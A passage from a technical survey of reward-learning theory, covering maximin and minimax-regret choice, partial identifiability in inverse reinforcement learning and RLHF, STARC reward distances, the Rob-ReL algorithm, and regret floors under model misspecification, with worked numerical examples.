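A developer may prefer a different policy from the one with the highest estimated worst case, perhaps because it is cheaper. A further theorem covers this case by bounding the whole set of near-maximin policies. For any shortfall δ above a threshold that the developer can compute from the data, with probability at least κ, every policy within δ/2 of the best on the sample is truly within δ of the maximin value, and every policy truly within δ is within 1.5δ on the sample. With δ = 0.1, the developer can choose freely among the policies within 0.05 of the sample's best. Both results still require the error-bound assumption,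 because the learner has to know a large enough μ.

### Maximin, minimax regret and Bayesian choice

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* lists maximin as one of three prominent criteria for choosing under ambiguity, along with minimax regret and maximizing subjective average welfare, the Bayesian approach. Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the chatbot example, that policy is A, whose regret is at most 0.30, compared with 0.40 for B.

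Choosing B over A, as maximin does here, raises the guaranteed reward by 0.10 but gives up as much as 0.40. Manski objected in 2004 that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic and can produce pathological decision rules. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats this criticism in adopting minimax regret.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a version of this objection. They show that ignoring all the data is maximin optimal for a large class of policy choices under partial identification with normally distributed estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), they state more concretely that maximin rules keep the status quo regardless of the data.

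This does not contradict Russell's theorem, because the two versions of maximin take the worst case over different things. The version that ignores data takes it over both the distribution P and the hidden state. For the chatbots, the worst P gives every chatbot an accuracy of 0. Their worst-case rewards are then 0, 0.20 and 0.25, so no rule can guarantee more than 0.25, and a developer who always picks C guarantees that much without grading any answers. Russell takes the worst case only over the hidden state and compares the learner with the maximin value under the actual P. The learner has to do well whether accuracies are high or low, so it needs data.

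Minimax regret can also favor splitting the population between options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives Manski's formula for two options with separate value ranges. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of each range, the share that gets B is

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

For chatbots A and B, the share of users who get B is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.40), or about 43%. If A is better by 0.40, the 43% who get B make the average regret 0.17. If B is better by 0.30, the 57% who get A make it 0.17 too. Adding C to the mixture would not lower the worst-case regret, so 0.17 is the smallest ε for which some policy in this example is near-optimal under every consistent reward. Maximin gives everyone B even when splitting is allowed.

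Montiel Olea and colleagues find the same tendency when the learner has only a finite sample. Once partial identification is severe enough, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and all of them sometimes randomize. They also show that every decision rule in their setting is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Ruling out dominated rules therefore eliminates none, so the choice of rule depends entirely on the criterion.

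Minimax regret has its own weakness, since adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer also considers a chatbot D, with an accuracy of 0.8 and a harmlessness anywhere from 0 to 1, so its reward lies between 0.40 and 0.90. D could beat A by 0.45, so A's largest regret rises from 0.30 to 0.45. B's stays at 0.40, and D's is 0.55. If the developer must pick a single chatbot, minimax regret now picks B instead of A, even though D has the largest regret of the three. Maximin picks B with or without D.

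A Bayesian developer would average over the possible harmlessness values. If all values within each range are equally likely, the expected rewards of A, B and C are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.525, so the developer would choose A. But A beats B only if A's expected harmlessness is above 0.4, and the accuracy grades provide no direct evidence about A's harmlessness. Unless the developer's prior beliefs link accuracy to harmlessness, the choice between A and B depends on the prior, however large the sample is. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* recommends minimax regret when a prior is hard to form.

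*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes a principled case for maximin too: natural axioms about preferences imply maximizing the worst-case expected utility over a convex set of probability distributions. How attractive this is depends on where the set comes from. A's range is wide because nobody has tested it. Maximin counts that ignorance against A, while minimax regret counts it in A's favor, since A's high upper limit raises the maximum regret of choosing either of the other two. For a property like harmlessness, a developer might reasonably want evidence that an untested system is harmless before choosing it, which favors maximin. But if the limits are so loose that every new system has a terrible worst case, maximin will select the familiar one almost regardless of its merits.

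### Learning over many rounds

Russell's learner makes one choice, using data that the choice does not affect. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that acts for T rounds and learns from the results. In each round, it picks an action, sees an outcome and uses a known formula to calculate its reward, which is between 0 and 1.

Here, a model assigns each action a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set, instead of the single distribution an ordinary model assigns. Nature can choose any distribution in the set each round, and its choice can depend on what the learner did before. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people's behavior can only be narrowed to a set of possibilities and may change in response to the robot.

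This makes realizability much easier to satisfy, because the learner's class only needs to contain a model whose constraints hold in the world, not an exact description of the world. For example, a model can make precise predictions about crockery and only loose ones about people.

The learner's benchmark is the maximin value of a true model M. Its maximin regret is

T × (maximin value of M) − (expected total reward),

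in the worst case over all environments that respect M. This differs from regret against the best action under the true reward. Appel and Kosoy avoid the stricter standard of the best action in hindsight because earlier work found sequential problems in which the unavoidable regret by that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

Several models can be true at once, and the learner has to do well on all of them. Suppose the developer now sees the full reward after each round, and in one model A, B and C earn at least 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50 on average. If A actually earns 0.95 every time, a learner that always picks B still has no regret under this model, because it earns 0.55, the highest average this model guarantees. If the class also contains a model in which A earns at least 0.90, that model is true too, so a learner with low regret on every true model has to average close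 to 0.90. Adding models with higher true lower bounds strengthens the guarantee but gives the learner more to learn.

### Prediction markets and informative actions

Appel and Kosoy's method alternates between estimating what each action will lead to and choosing an action. For a finite class, the estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they fall outside what the model allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true model, its bettor would profit reliably and end up with more than this fixed total, which is impossible. The odds must therefore eventually agree with every true model on the actions that the learner takes.

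Predictions can agree with a true model and still be too optimistic if the model gives only a lower limit on reward. Suppose an action always earns 0.8, a true model guarantees at least 0.7, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never violates the model, but the learner keeps expecting too much. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever predicted rewards are systematically too high.

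To choose an action, the algorithm looks for a probability distribution over actions such that any model under which the learner would do badly also predicts outcomes visibly different from the current estimate. The learner then either earns a good reward or gains information. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much regret can remain when the difference in predictions is about ε. Because each model predicts a set of distributions, this difference has to be one-sided. A model counts as close to the estimate if its set nearly contains the estimated distribution, even if the set also contains many others.

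The resulting bound is

maximin regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where β limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates and α limits their total overoptimism, each with probability at least 1 − δ. For a finite class, the market achieves β = ln(2 × number of models/δ). With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, β is about 12.2 however many rounds there are. Over 10,000 rounds α is about 470, or 0.047 per round.

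If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly like √T, so running 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round by about a factor of ten. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below order T^q for any q < 1. Between these cases, the upper and lower bounds differ. For example, when dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2), ignoring factors from estimation error.

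Appel and Kosoy apply the method to two known problems. In robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the sets of distributions, their regret bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the model class, while the previous bound grew with its square. In robust sequential decision problems with a finite number of situations and actions, their regret bound grows with the number of episodes T as √T, while the previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm for the sequential problem is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret.

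The method also requires the learner to see enough of each outcome to calculate the reward. It can handle a chatbot whose users behave unpredictably, as long as graders score every conversation for both accuracy and harmlessness. If they score only accuracy, the learner cannot calculate the reward in any round, and the regret bound no longer applies.

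## Human data that fits many reward functions equally well

The maximin guarantees take the set of consistent models as given. In reward learning, this is called the feasible set, and it depends on the comparisons people have made or their demonstrations of how they act. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards stay in the feasible set however much data people provide.

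In their setting, an agent makes a sequence of decisions. In state s, it takes action a, moves to a new state s′ with probabilities fixed by the environment, and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected return. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite stretch of one.

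### Changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The step into a state adds its Φ, and the next step subtracts the same amount, after discounting. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(starting state) remains. All policies therefore lose the same amount of value, so their ranking stays the same. In the one-decision version, the same constant is added to the reward of every response to a prompt, which does not change the comparison probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model.

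When an action can lead to several outcomes, redistribution raises the reward for one and lowers it for another so that the action's expected reward stays the same. It can also change the reward of any transition that never happens. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The broadest class, optimality-preserving transformations, allows any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. For a single choice among three actions, such a transformation can turn the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) into (1, 0, 0.9).

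Different kinds of data rule out different changes:

| Unlimited data | Changes that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Policy of a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; any change on unreachable transitions |
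| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change on impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and any change on impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

The optimal expert in the table takes every optimal action with positive probability. The noisily rational expert follows one of two standard models. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A maximum causal entropy expert maximizes the expected return plus a bonus for randomness in its actions. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to returns instead of rewards.

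Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.4, a risky one earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the process then ends. The risky action is better, since it earns 0.5 on average. A person who never makes mistakes ranks the outcome worth 1 first, the safe outcome second and the outcome worth 0 last. They would give the same ranking if the safe outcome were worth 0.6, but the safe action would then be better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the top outcome to the safe one 65% of the time if the safe one is worth 0.4, and 60% of the time if it is worth 0.6. With enough repeated comparisons, the learner can tell the two cases apart, but this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. A person who makes no mistakes could supply the missing information by comparing the safe outcome with the risky action's gamble between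 1 and 0.

### An ambiguity that becomes harmful when the environment changes

Ambiguity is harmless for a task if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer. Every source in the table except noiseless comparisons meets this condition when the task is to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. The condition is harder to meet if the learner needs the full ranking of policies, for instance because its optimizer may stop at a mediocre policy. The noisily rational expert's policy still determines that ranking, but the optimal expert's usually does not.

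Suppose a robot learns from a courier who can walk or ride to a customer. Walking always delivers the parcel intact. Riding damages it half the time, but is faster. Two rewards fit the courier's behavior:

| | Walk | Ride, parcel intact | Ride, parcel damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Riding has an expected reward of 0.6 in both rows, so an optimal courier always rides under either reward, and a noisily rational one rides equally often under both. The learned reward reverses the customer's view of damage, but a robot that maximizes it still makes the right decision, which is to ride.

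Now suppose better packaging keeps 90% of parcels intact. Riding is truly worth 0.92, but its value under the learned reward is only 0.28, so the robot walks and has a regret of 0.42. More demonstrations with the old packaging would not have prevented this.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. If redistribution does not change the data, then for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, even slightly, the learned expected reward in the new environment can be any number. With rewards of −9.4 for an intact parcel and 10.6 for a damaged one, riding still averages 0.6 in the old environment. If the share of intact parcels rises from 50% to 51%, the average falls to 0.4 and the robot walks.

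That example works only if rewards can be extreme. If the developer knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every reward function that fits the data values riding between 0.592 and 0.608 after the one-point change, so the robot still rides. The ambiguity disappears if the reward is restricted to depend only on the state and action, but the learned reward for riding is then 0.6 whatever happens to the parcel. If the share of intact parcels fell to 10%, the true value of riding would be 0.28, but the robot would still ride.

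Comparisons can help here because people can judge the outcomes directly. A few dozen comparisons of an intact parcel with a damaged one would very probably identify the right reward. But comparisons of outcomes that were possible in the old environment provide no information about an outcome that could not occur there, such as a parcel delivered to the wrong house.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a similar result for the discount rate in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an action leads to a waiting state and the payoff comes one step later. Potential shaping with Φ = 100 at the waiting state adds 100γ to the reward for entering it and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the two changes cancel, because the first is 90 and the second, one step later, is discounted to −90. If the robot later plans with γ = 0.95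 on the same reward, the first is still 90 but the second is discounted to −95. The total of −5 could easily make waiting look like a mistake.

### Distances that bound regret

A developer would like to know whether two rewards are equivalent and, if not, how much damage a slightly wrong reward can do. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor guide to that damage, because multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far away without changing any decision. Two very small rewards can also be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

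Skalse and Abate therefore require a distance d to bound regret from both sides. Let J₁ be a policy's value under reward R₁, and let its range be the gap between the best and worst policies. The distance is sound if, for some constant U,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × d(R₁, R₂)

whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The left side is what someone loses, under R₁, by switching from π₁ to π₂ on the advice of R₂. The distance is complete if, for some positive constant L, there is always such a switch that loses at least L × range × d(R₁, R₂). A small distance then guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees that some switch is costly.

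Their STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison") have both properties. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For repeated choices among three actions in a single state, step 1 can subtract the average reward. The standard version of the metric uses Euclidean length and halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0) are then about 0.09 apart. Someone who fully optimizes the second reward when the first is true loses 10% of the range. The worst switch, from the first action to a mixture of 90% the second and 10% the third, loses 19%, although the second reward rates the two policies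 equally. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1, 1) rank all policies in opposite orders and have a distance of 1.

Any other distance that is sound and complete agrees with these metrics up to constant factors. These constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.09 can correspond to different losses in different environments.

The developer cannot calculate how far a learned reward is from the unknown true reward, but that distance is at most the largest distance between any two rewards in the feasible set. With unlimited data from a noisily rational expert, this bound is 0 in the original environment. Skalse and Abate show that it is 1, the highest possible value, in an environment with different transition probabilities. It is also 1 if the discount rate is different, unless actions have no effect on where the agent goes next.

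### When the demonstrator does not follow the assumed model

So far the learner has known how the expert chooses actions. In practice, people are neither optimal nor exactly Boltzmann-rational, so IRL also suffers from misspecification. (Comparisons have the same problem when people do not follow Bradley–Terry.)

Let f(R) be the policy that the learner expects from a person with reward R, and g(R) the policy that such a person really follows. The learner observes g(R*) for the true reward R* and returns some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

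- Whenever f(R̂) = g(R*), the rewards R̂ and R* are equivalent.
- The model f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner never meets data it considers impossible.
- If f were correct, it would identify the reward up to equivalence.
- The models f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, the same ranking of all policies. A weaker version of the definition requires only a distance of at most ε instead of equivalence.

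If the third condition holds, we can check the whole definition by testing whether the real person always behaves exactly as f predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. Suppose the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, but the person has β = 2. The person's choices are more consistent than the learner expects, so it concludes that every reward is twice as large as it is. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the mistake is harmless.

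Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness. If the learner just needs the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model requires only that the person take every action with positive probability and take the optimal ones most often. For example, someone might choose the best of three actions 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, even if the second is nearly as good as the best and the third is terrible. The learner would wrongly conclude that the second and third are equally good, but it would still find the best action.

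The model of a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any misspecification. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the learner needs only the optimal policies. Suppose a person values a small prize today at 0.8 and a large one tomorrow at 1, but discounts tomorrow by a factor of 0.7. The person takes the small prize, since 0.8 is more than 0.7. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers that the small prize is worth at least 0.9 times as much as the large one. If the learner then plans for a user who values the prizes the same way but does have a discount factor of 0.9, it takes the small prize, worth 0.8, when waiting for the large one is worth 0.9.

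These strong negative results apply only to guarantees that must hold for every possible reward. A developer who can rule out most rewards in advance might still learn something useful from an imperfect model, as the parcel example with rewards between 0 and 1 suggests.

### Measuring what the ambiguity costs

The equivalence test of Skalse and colleagues rejects a feasible set if any two of its rewards lead to different policies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the difference may hardly matter. In their example, the feasible set contains two rewards for three actions, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0). The optimal actions differ, but always taking the first action loses at most Δ under either reward.

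They describe a task by a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. For finding a policy, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. Each piece of feedback restricts the feasible set, and several pieces restrict it to the rewards that satisfy them all. The learner then picks the x that has the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task:

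uninformativeness = min over x of (max over feasible r of L(r, x)).

When the loss is regret, this is the minimax regret criterion, not maximin. With Δ = 0.1, the best policy takes the first action 91% of the time and the second 9% of the time, for a worst-case regret of 0.091. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend an equal mixture of the two, but that would have a regret of 0.5 under the first reward.)

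Most reward-learning methods instead pick some reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. But the best single reward to give a planner may lie outside that set. Lazzati and Metelli's *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a driver who is late and doing 100 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The driver may always drive fast or may speed only when late, so for a day with plenty of time, one feasible reward predicts 100 km/h and the other predicts 50. A reward that predicts 75 is certainly wrong, but its error is at most 25 km/h, while either feasible reward could be off by 50.

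The same can happen when the task is to choose an action. Suppose the feasible set contains (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5) and all weighted averages of the two. None of these rewards makes the third action the only optimal one. A planner given one of them may therefore take the first or second action and have a regret of 1. If the planner is instead given a reward outside the set under which the third action is best, its regret is at most 0.5.

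How much the robust choice reduces the worst-case error depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance between rewards, the robust choice can at most halve that error, but for planning it can eliminate it. Suppose the data show only that one policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere fits the data because it makes every policy optimal, but a planner given this reward may choose the worst policy. A reward that makes the demonstrated policy the only optimal one also fits, and it leads the planner to copy the expert with zero regret. The best reward also depends on the task, so a developer with two tasks may need two different rewards.

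### Rob-ReL and its finite-sample guarantee

Joar Skalse, a lead author of the work on invariances, has called for PAC-like generalization bounds for reward learning. The invariance results describe what remains unknown even with unlimited data, and the STARC metrics convert an error in the reward into a bound on regret, but neither gives a sample size. Lazzati and Metelli give one for a narrow task, using an algorithm called Rob-ReL.

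Rob-ReL estimates how strongly a person prefers one given policy, π₁, to another, π₂, measured as the difference in their values under the person's unknown reward. It does not choose a policy. It accepts three types of feedback: demonstrations by experts whose regret is below a known limit, noiseless comparisons of trajectories, and noiseless comparisons of policies. The feedback can come from several environments if they share the same finite sets of states and actions and the same number of steps, H. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

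A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action. The algorithm uses this in three steps:

1. Estimate the visit frequencies of each policy by counting them in recorded trajectories. In the environments with demonstrations, also explore to estimate the transition probabilities, because checking whether an expert is nearly optimal requires knowing how well anyone could do.
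2. Find the largest value M and the smallest value m of the difference between π₁ and π₂ over the estimated feasible set. An iterative method adjusts the reward to push the difference up or down, and adjusts penalties for violating the feedback.
3. Output the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and report (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error.

The midpoint is the robust choice because it is equally far from the two extremes. Step 2 is a convex optimization problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

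The guarantee requires some reward to satisfy every piece of feedback with a margin of at least ξ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of Rob-ReL is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and its reported worst-case error is within ε of the true one. With S states and A actions, the number of trajectories it needs from each policy is at most of order

SAH⁵ ln(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²),

up to logarithmic factors. For exploration in each environment with demonstrations, S + ln(1/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). With k pieces of feedback, the number of iterations is at most of order

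H^(5/2)/(ξε²) × (√(SA) + √H/ξ) × (1 + √(Hk(H/ξ² + SA)))².

Both bounds are polynomial but far too large to guide practice. For 12 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, with ε = ξ = 0.1, the first is over a billion trajectories per policy, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With six pieces of feedback, the second is about 26 billion iterations.

Like Russell's maximin guarantee, this one can fail if the true reward function lies outside the feasible set, and a single mistaken comparison can exclude it. A PAC bound for reward learning in general would have to handle such mistakes and cover choosing a policy as well as comparing two policies.

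Lazzati and Metelli tried Rob-ReL on a toy road of that size, where a simulated person called Alice assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle. One policy always steers right and the other always steers left, and Alice's true preference for the first over the second is 0.39. They gave the algorithm one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. They also gave it the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment did not test the sample bound. After 1,200 iterations, the algorithm found that the preference could lie anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. It output 0.2, which has a worst-case error of 0.82, half the 1.64 possible with an arbitrary feasible reward. The actual error was 0.19. Because the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback do not establish which policy Alice prefers.

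## When the true reward lies outside the model class: regret bounds and their floor

Most sample-size guarantees for RLHF assume that the developer's class of candidate rewards contains the true one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a typical guarantee of this kind in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their learner fits a preference model from a finite class by maximum likelihood, then optimizes a policy against it with the usual KL penalty. If the class contains the true model and the data cover the best policy, the learner comes within *a* of the best penalized value after a number of comparisons that grows only like 1/*a*. Without the penalty, the number has to grow like 1/*a*².

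These rates no longer apply when no candidate is right, because some regret may remain however much data people provide. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out how much regret may remain when responses are rated numerically.

### From prediction error to regret

The reference policy generates N_a responses to each of N_x randomly drawn prompts, and each response is rated once, giving N = N_x × N_a ratings. Each rating equals the true reward plus random noise and is at most R_max in absolute value. Value regression picks the candidate with the smallest mean squared difference from the ratings.

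The approximation error of the class F is

ε = the minimum over f in F of the average of (f(x, a) − r(x, a))²,

where the average runs over prompts and over the reference policy's responses. Here ε is a property of the class and the data source, not a tolerance that the developer chooses. If ε = 0.0001, the best candidate has a typical error of 0.01.

The best candidate can have a small average error and still be far off on a rare response. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response 1% of the time, and the candidate overrates that response by 0.1 but is exactly right about the others. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so its root-mean-square error is 0.01. If the response is truly 0.09 worse than the best one, the candidate ranks it first. A policy that always gives the top-ranked response then has a regret of 0.09, nine times the root-mean-square error.

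The coverage coefficient measures how bad this can get. For a policy π that gives a single response π(x) to each prompt, it is

C(π) = the average over prompts of 1/π_ref(π(x) | x).

A policy that always gives responses with a probability of 1% under the reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 100. The regret bound follows in three steps, where f̂ is the fitted reward, π̂ the policy that follows it and π* the best policy:

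1. Split the regret into two errors. Since f̂ ranks π̂'s response at least as high as π*'s, the regret on a prompt is at most the amount by which f̂ underrates π*'s response plus the amount by which it overrates π̂'s.
2. Bound each error. If the reference policy gives a response with probability q, the response contributes q × (error)² to the mean squared error m on that prompt. The error is therefore at most √(m/q).
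3. Average over prompts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of √(m/q) is at most √(Cγ²), where γ² is the mean squared error over all prompts.

The total is at most 2γ√C. Since π̂ is unknown in advance, Lee and colleagues calculate C using, for each prompt, the rarest response that some candidate ranks first. Penalizing poorly covered policies can replace this C with the coverage coefficient of the best policy alone. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) contains the same inequality for randomized policies. If a policy gives response a with probability q(a) and the reference policy gives it with probability p(a), the sum of q(a)²/p(a) replaces 1/q.

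Lee and colleagues improve the bound slightly, to 2γ√(C − 1), by excluding each prompt's average error from γ², because that error does not affect the ranking of responses.

What remains is to bound γ². For value regression over a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

γ² ≤ 2ε + [(22M² + 4M·R_max)/N_x + 18σ²/N] × ln(|F|/δ),

where M is the largest absolute value of any candidate and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the noise. If M and σ are no larger than R_max and each prompt has only a few responses, the regret is therefore of order

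√(Cε) + R_max √(C ln|F| / N).

The second term shrinks to zero as the data grow, but the first does not. For C = 100, ε = 0.0001 and R_max = 1, √(Cε) is 0.1, which is ten times the best candidate's typical error. With the constants included, the bound approaches 2√(99 × 2 × 0.0001), or about 0.28, as N grows. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one response per prompt, all rewards and ratings lie between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. Misspecification then accounts for most of the bound on γ² once there are more than about 1.5 million ratings. The star estimator, a more elaborate procedure than value regression, replaces 2ε with ε, which lowers the limit from 0.28 to 0.20.

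Agnostic learning of yes-or-no labels has no such multiplier, because the learner predicts on the same distribution that produced its data. A policy that follows a fitted reward shifts away from that distribution toward responses that the reward model overrates.

### A floor for every learner

Lee and colleagues show that no learner can avoid the √(Cε) term in the worst case. Their theorem covers any C ≥ 2, any ε up to R_max²/(32C), any whole number d ≥ 1 and any N ≥ Cd. For each such combination, they construct a problem with 2^d candidates, a coverage coefficient of C, and a list of possible true rewards whose approximation error is exactly ε. For every learner, at least one reward on the list forces an expected regret of at least

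(1/48) × [√(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N)].

For every learner, some reward on the list also makes the regret at least half this large with probability at least 1/8. This holds even if the learner knows the candidates, the reference policy, ε and the list in advance, and can output any policy, including one that matches no candidate.

The proof uses a problem in which the learner doesn't know many small facts, each of which matters for one prompt. In an example with C = 100, ε = 0.0001, R_max = 1 and a million ratings, each prompt has two responses, a common one that the reference policy gives 99% of the time and a rare one that it gives 1% of the time. The common response is always worth 0.5. On half of the data, which is spread over 4,300 prompts, the rare response is worth either 0.641 or 0.359, independently for each prompt. Every candidate reward function assigns it 0.5, so the approximation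 error is ½ × 0.01 × 0.141² = 0.0001.

About 5,000 ratings concern rare responses to these 4,300 prompts, little more than one per prompt. Each rating is 0 or 1, so for each prompt the learner has to guess from roughly one rating whether the chance of a 1 is 64% or 36%. Ratings for other prompts don't help. Lee and colleagues use Assouad's lemma to prove that, for any learner, there is a reward on the list for which it chooses the worse response at least a quarter of the time on average. The regret is therefore at least ½ × 0.141 × ¼, or about 0.018.

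The other half of the data produces the sampling term in the same way. It is spread over d prompts with two responses each, and whichever response is better at each prompt, some candidate is correct on all d prompts. The two responses differ in reward by an amount proportional to √(Cd/N), which is small enough that N ratings leave the sign of the difference uncertain.

With √(Cε) = 0.1, the factor of 1/48 guarantees a regret of only about 0.002 from misspecification. The proof gives a stronger lower bound, √(Cε)/(4√2), which is the 0.018 above. The upper bound for value regression is 0.28. The proof's lower bound and this upper bound therefore scale the same way with C and ε, but differ by a factor of about 16 in this example.

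The floor also depends on the number of prompts growing in proportion to N, so the theorem does not show that regret persists forever on a fixed set of prompts. If the 4,300 prompts stayed the same and the number of ratings rose to 100 million, there would be about 116 ratings of the rare response to each prompt. A learner that followed the majority of those ratings would choose correctly more than 99% of the time, but it would have to ignore the candidates, which all score the two responses equally. For chatbots, whose users constantly write new prompts, it seems more realistic to assume that the number of prompts grows with the data.

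A candidate with an average squared error of ε can also have much larger errors on particular responses. In the example, the best candidate is wrong by 0.141 about the rare response. If a candidate were within 0.01 of the truth on every response, following it would give a regret of at most 0.02 whatever the coverage. Value regression might still select another candidate with a lower average error but larger errors on rare responses. Lee and colleagues point to an existing method, disagreement-based regression, that avoids multiplying the largest error by the coverage coefficient.

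### Earlier lower bounds for linear models

The earlier theory measured misspecification by the largest error, u, instead of the average squared error. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tasks with H successive decisions and rewards predicted from d features. They proved that a learner may need a number of trials exponential in H even if a linear function of the features predicts the value of every policy to within an error of order √(H/d). This is true even if the learner knows exactly how actions change the state, so not knowing the reward is enough to make the problem hard.

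Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, traced the difficulty to a problem with a single decision, in which the features allow accurate approximation but provide no useful information. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) worked out this case in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. One of k actions has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −u and u. Such vectors exist in d dimensions whenever d ≥ 8 ln k / u².

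A linear model fits well whichever action wins. If its weights equal the winner's feature vector, it predicts exactly 1 for the winner and within u of 0 for every other action. But the learner can't tell from the features which action wins, so it has to try (k + 1)/2 of the k actions on average. With 8,192 features, as in LLaMA 70B, there can be about 28,000 actions at u = 0.1 and about 10 billion at u = 0.15.

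Lattimore and colleagues also show that the learner can try far fewer actions if it accepts more regret. It can try about 4d ln ln d actions, fit a linear model to their rewards, and find an action with a regret of at most about 2u(1 + √(2d)). The learner chooses the actions it tries so that the fitted model is reliable in every direction of feature space. The bound then depends on √d, where d is the number of features, instead of on √C, where C is the coverage coefficient. With 8,192 features, the method tries about 72,000 actions and the regret bound is 258u. For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if u is below about 0.004.

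Misspecification continues to add regret even as the learner collects more data. Over n rounds, the regret bound of Lattimore and colleagues includes a term of order un√d ln n, so the average regret per round need not approach zero. For more general classes, the bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also adds a term of √B per step, where √B is the largest error of the best candidate.

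The new lower bound from Lee and colleagues instead uses the average squared error and a fixed dataset. This makes it closer to ordinary reward modelling, where developers minimize an average loss on responses that an earlier model produced.

### Ratings mislead where differences do not

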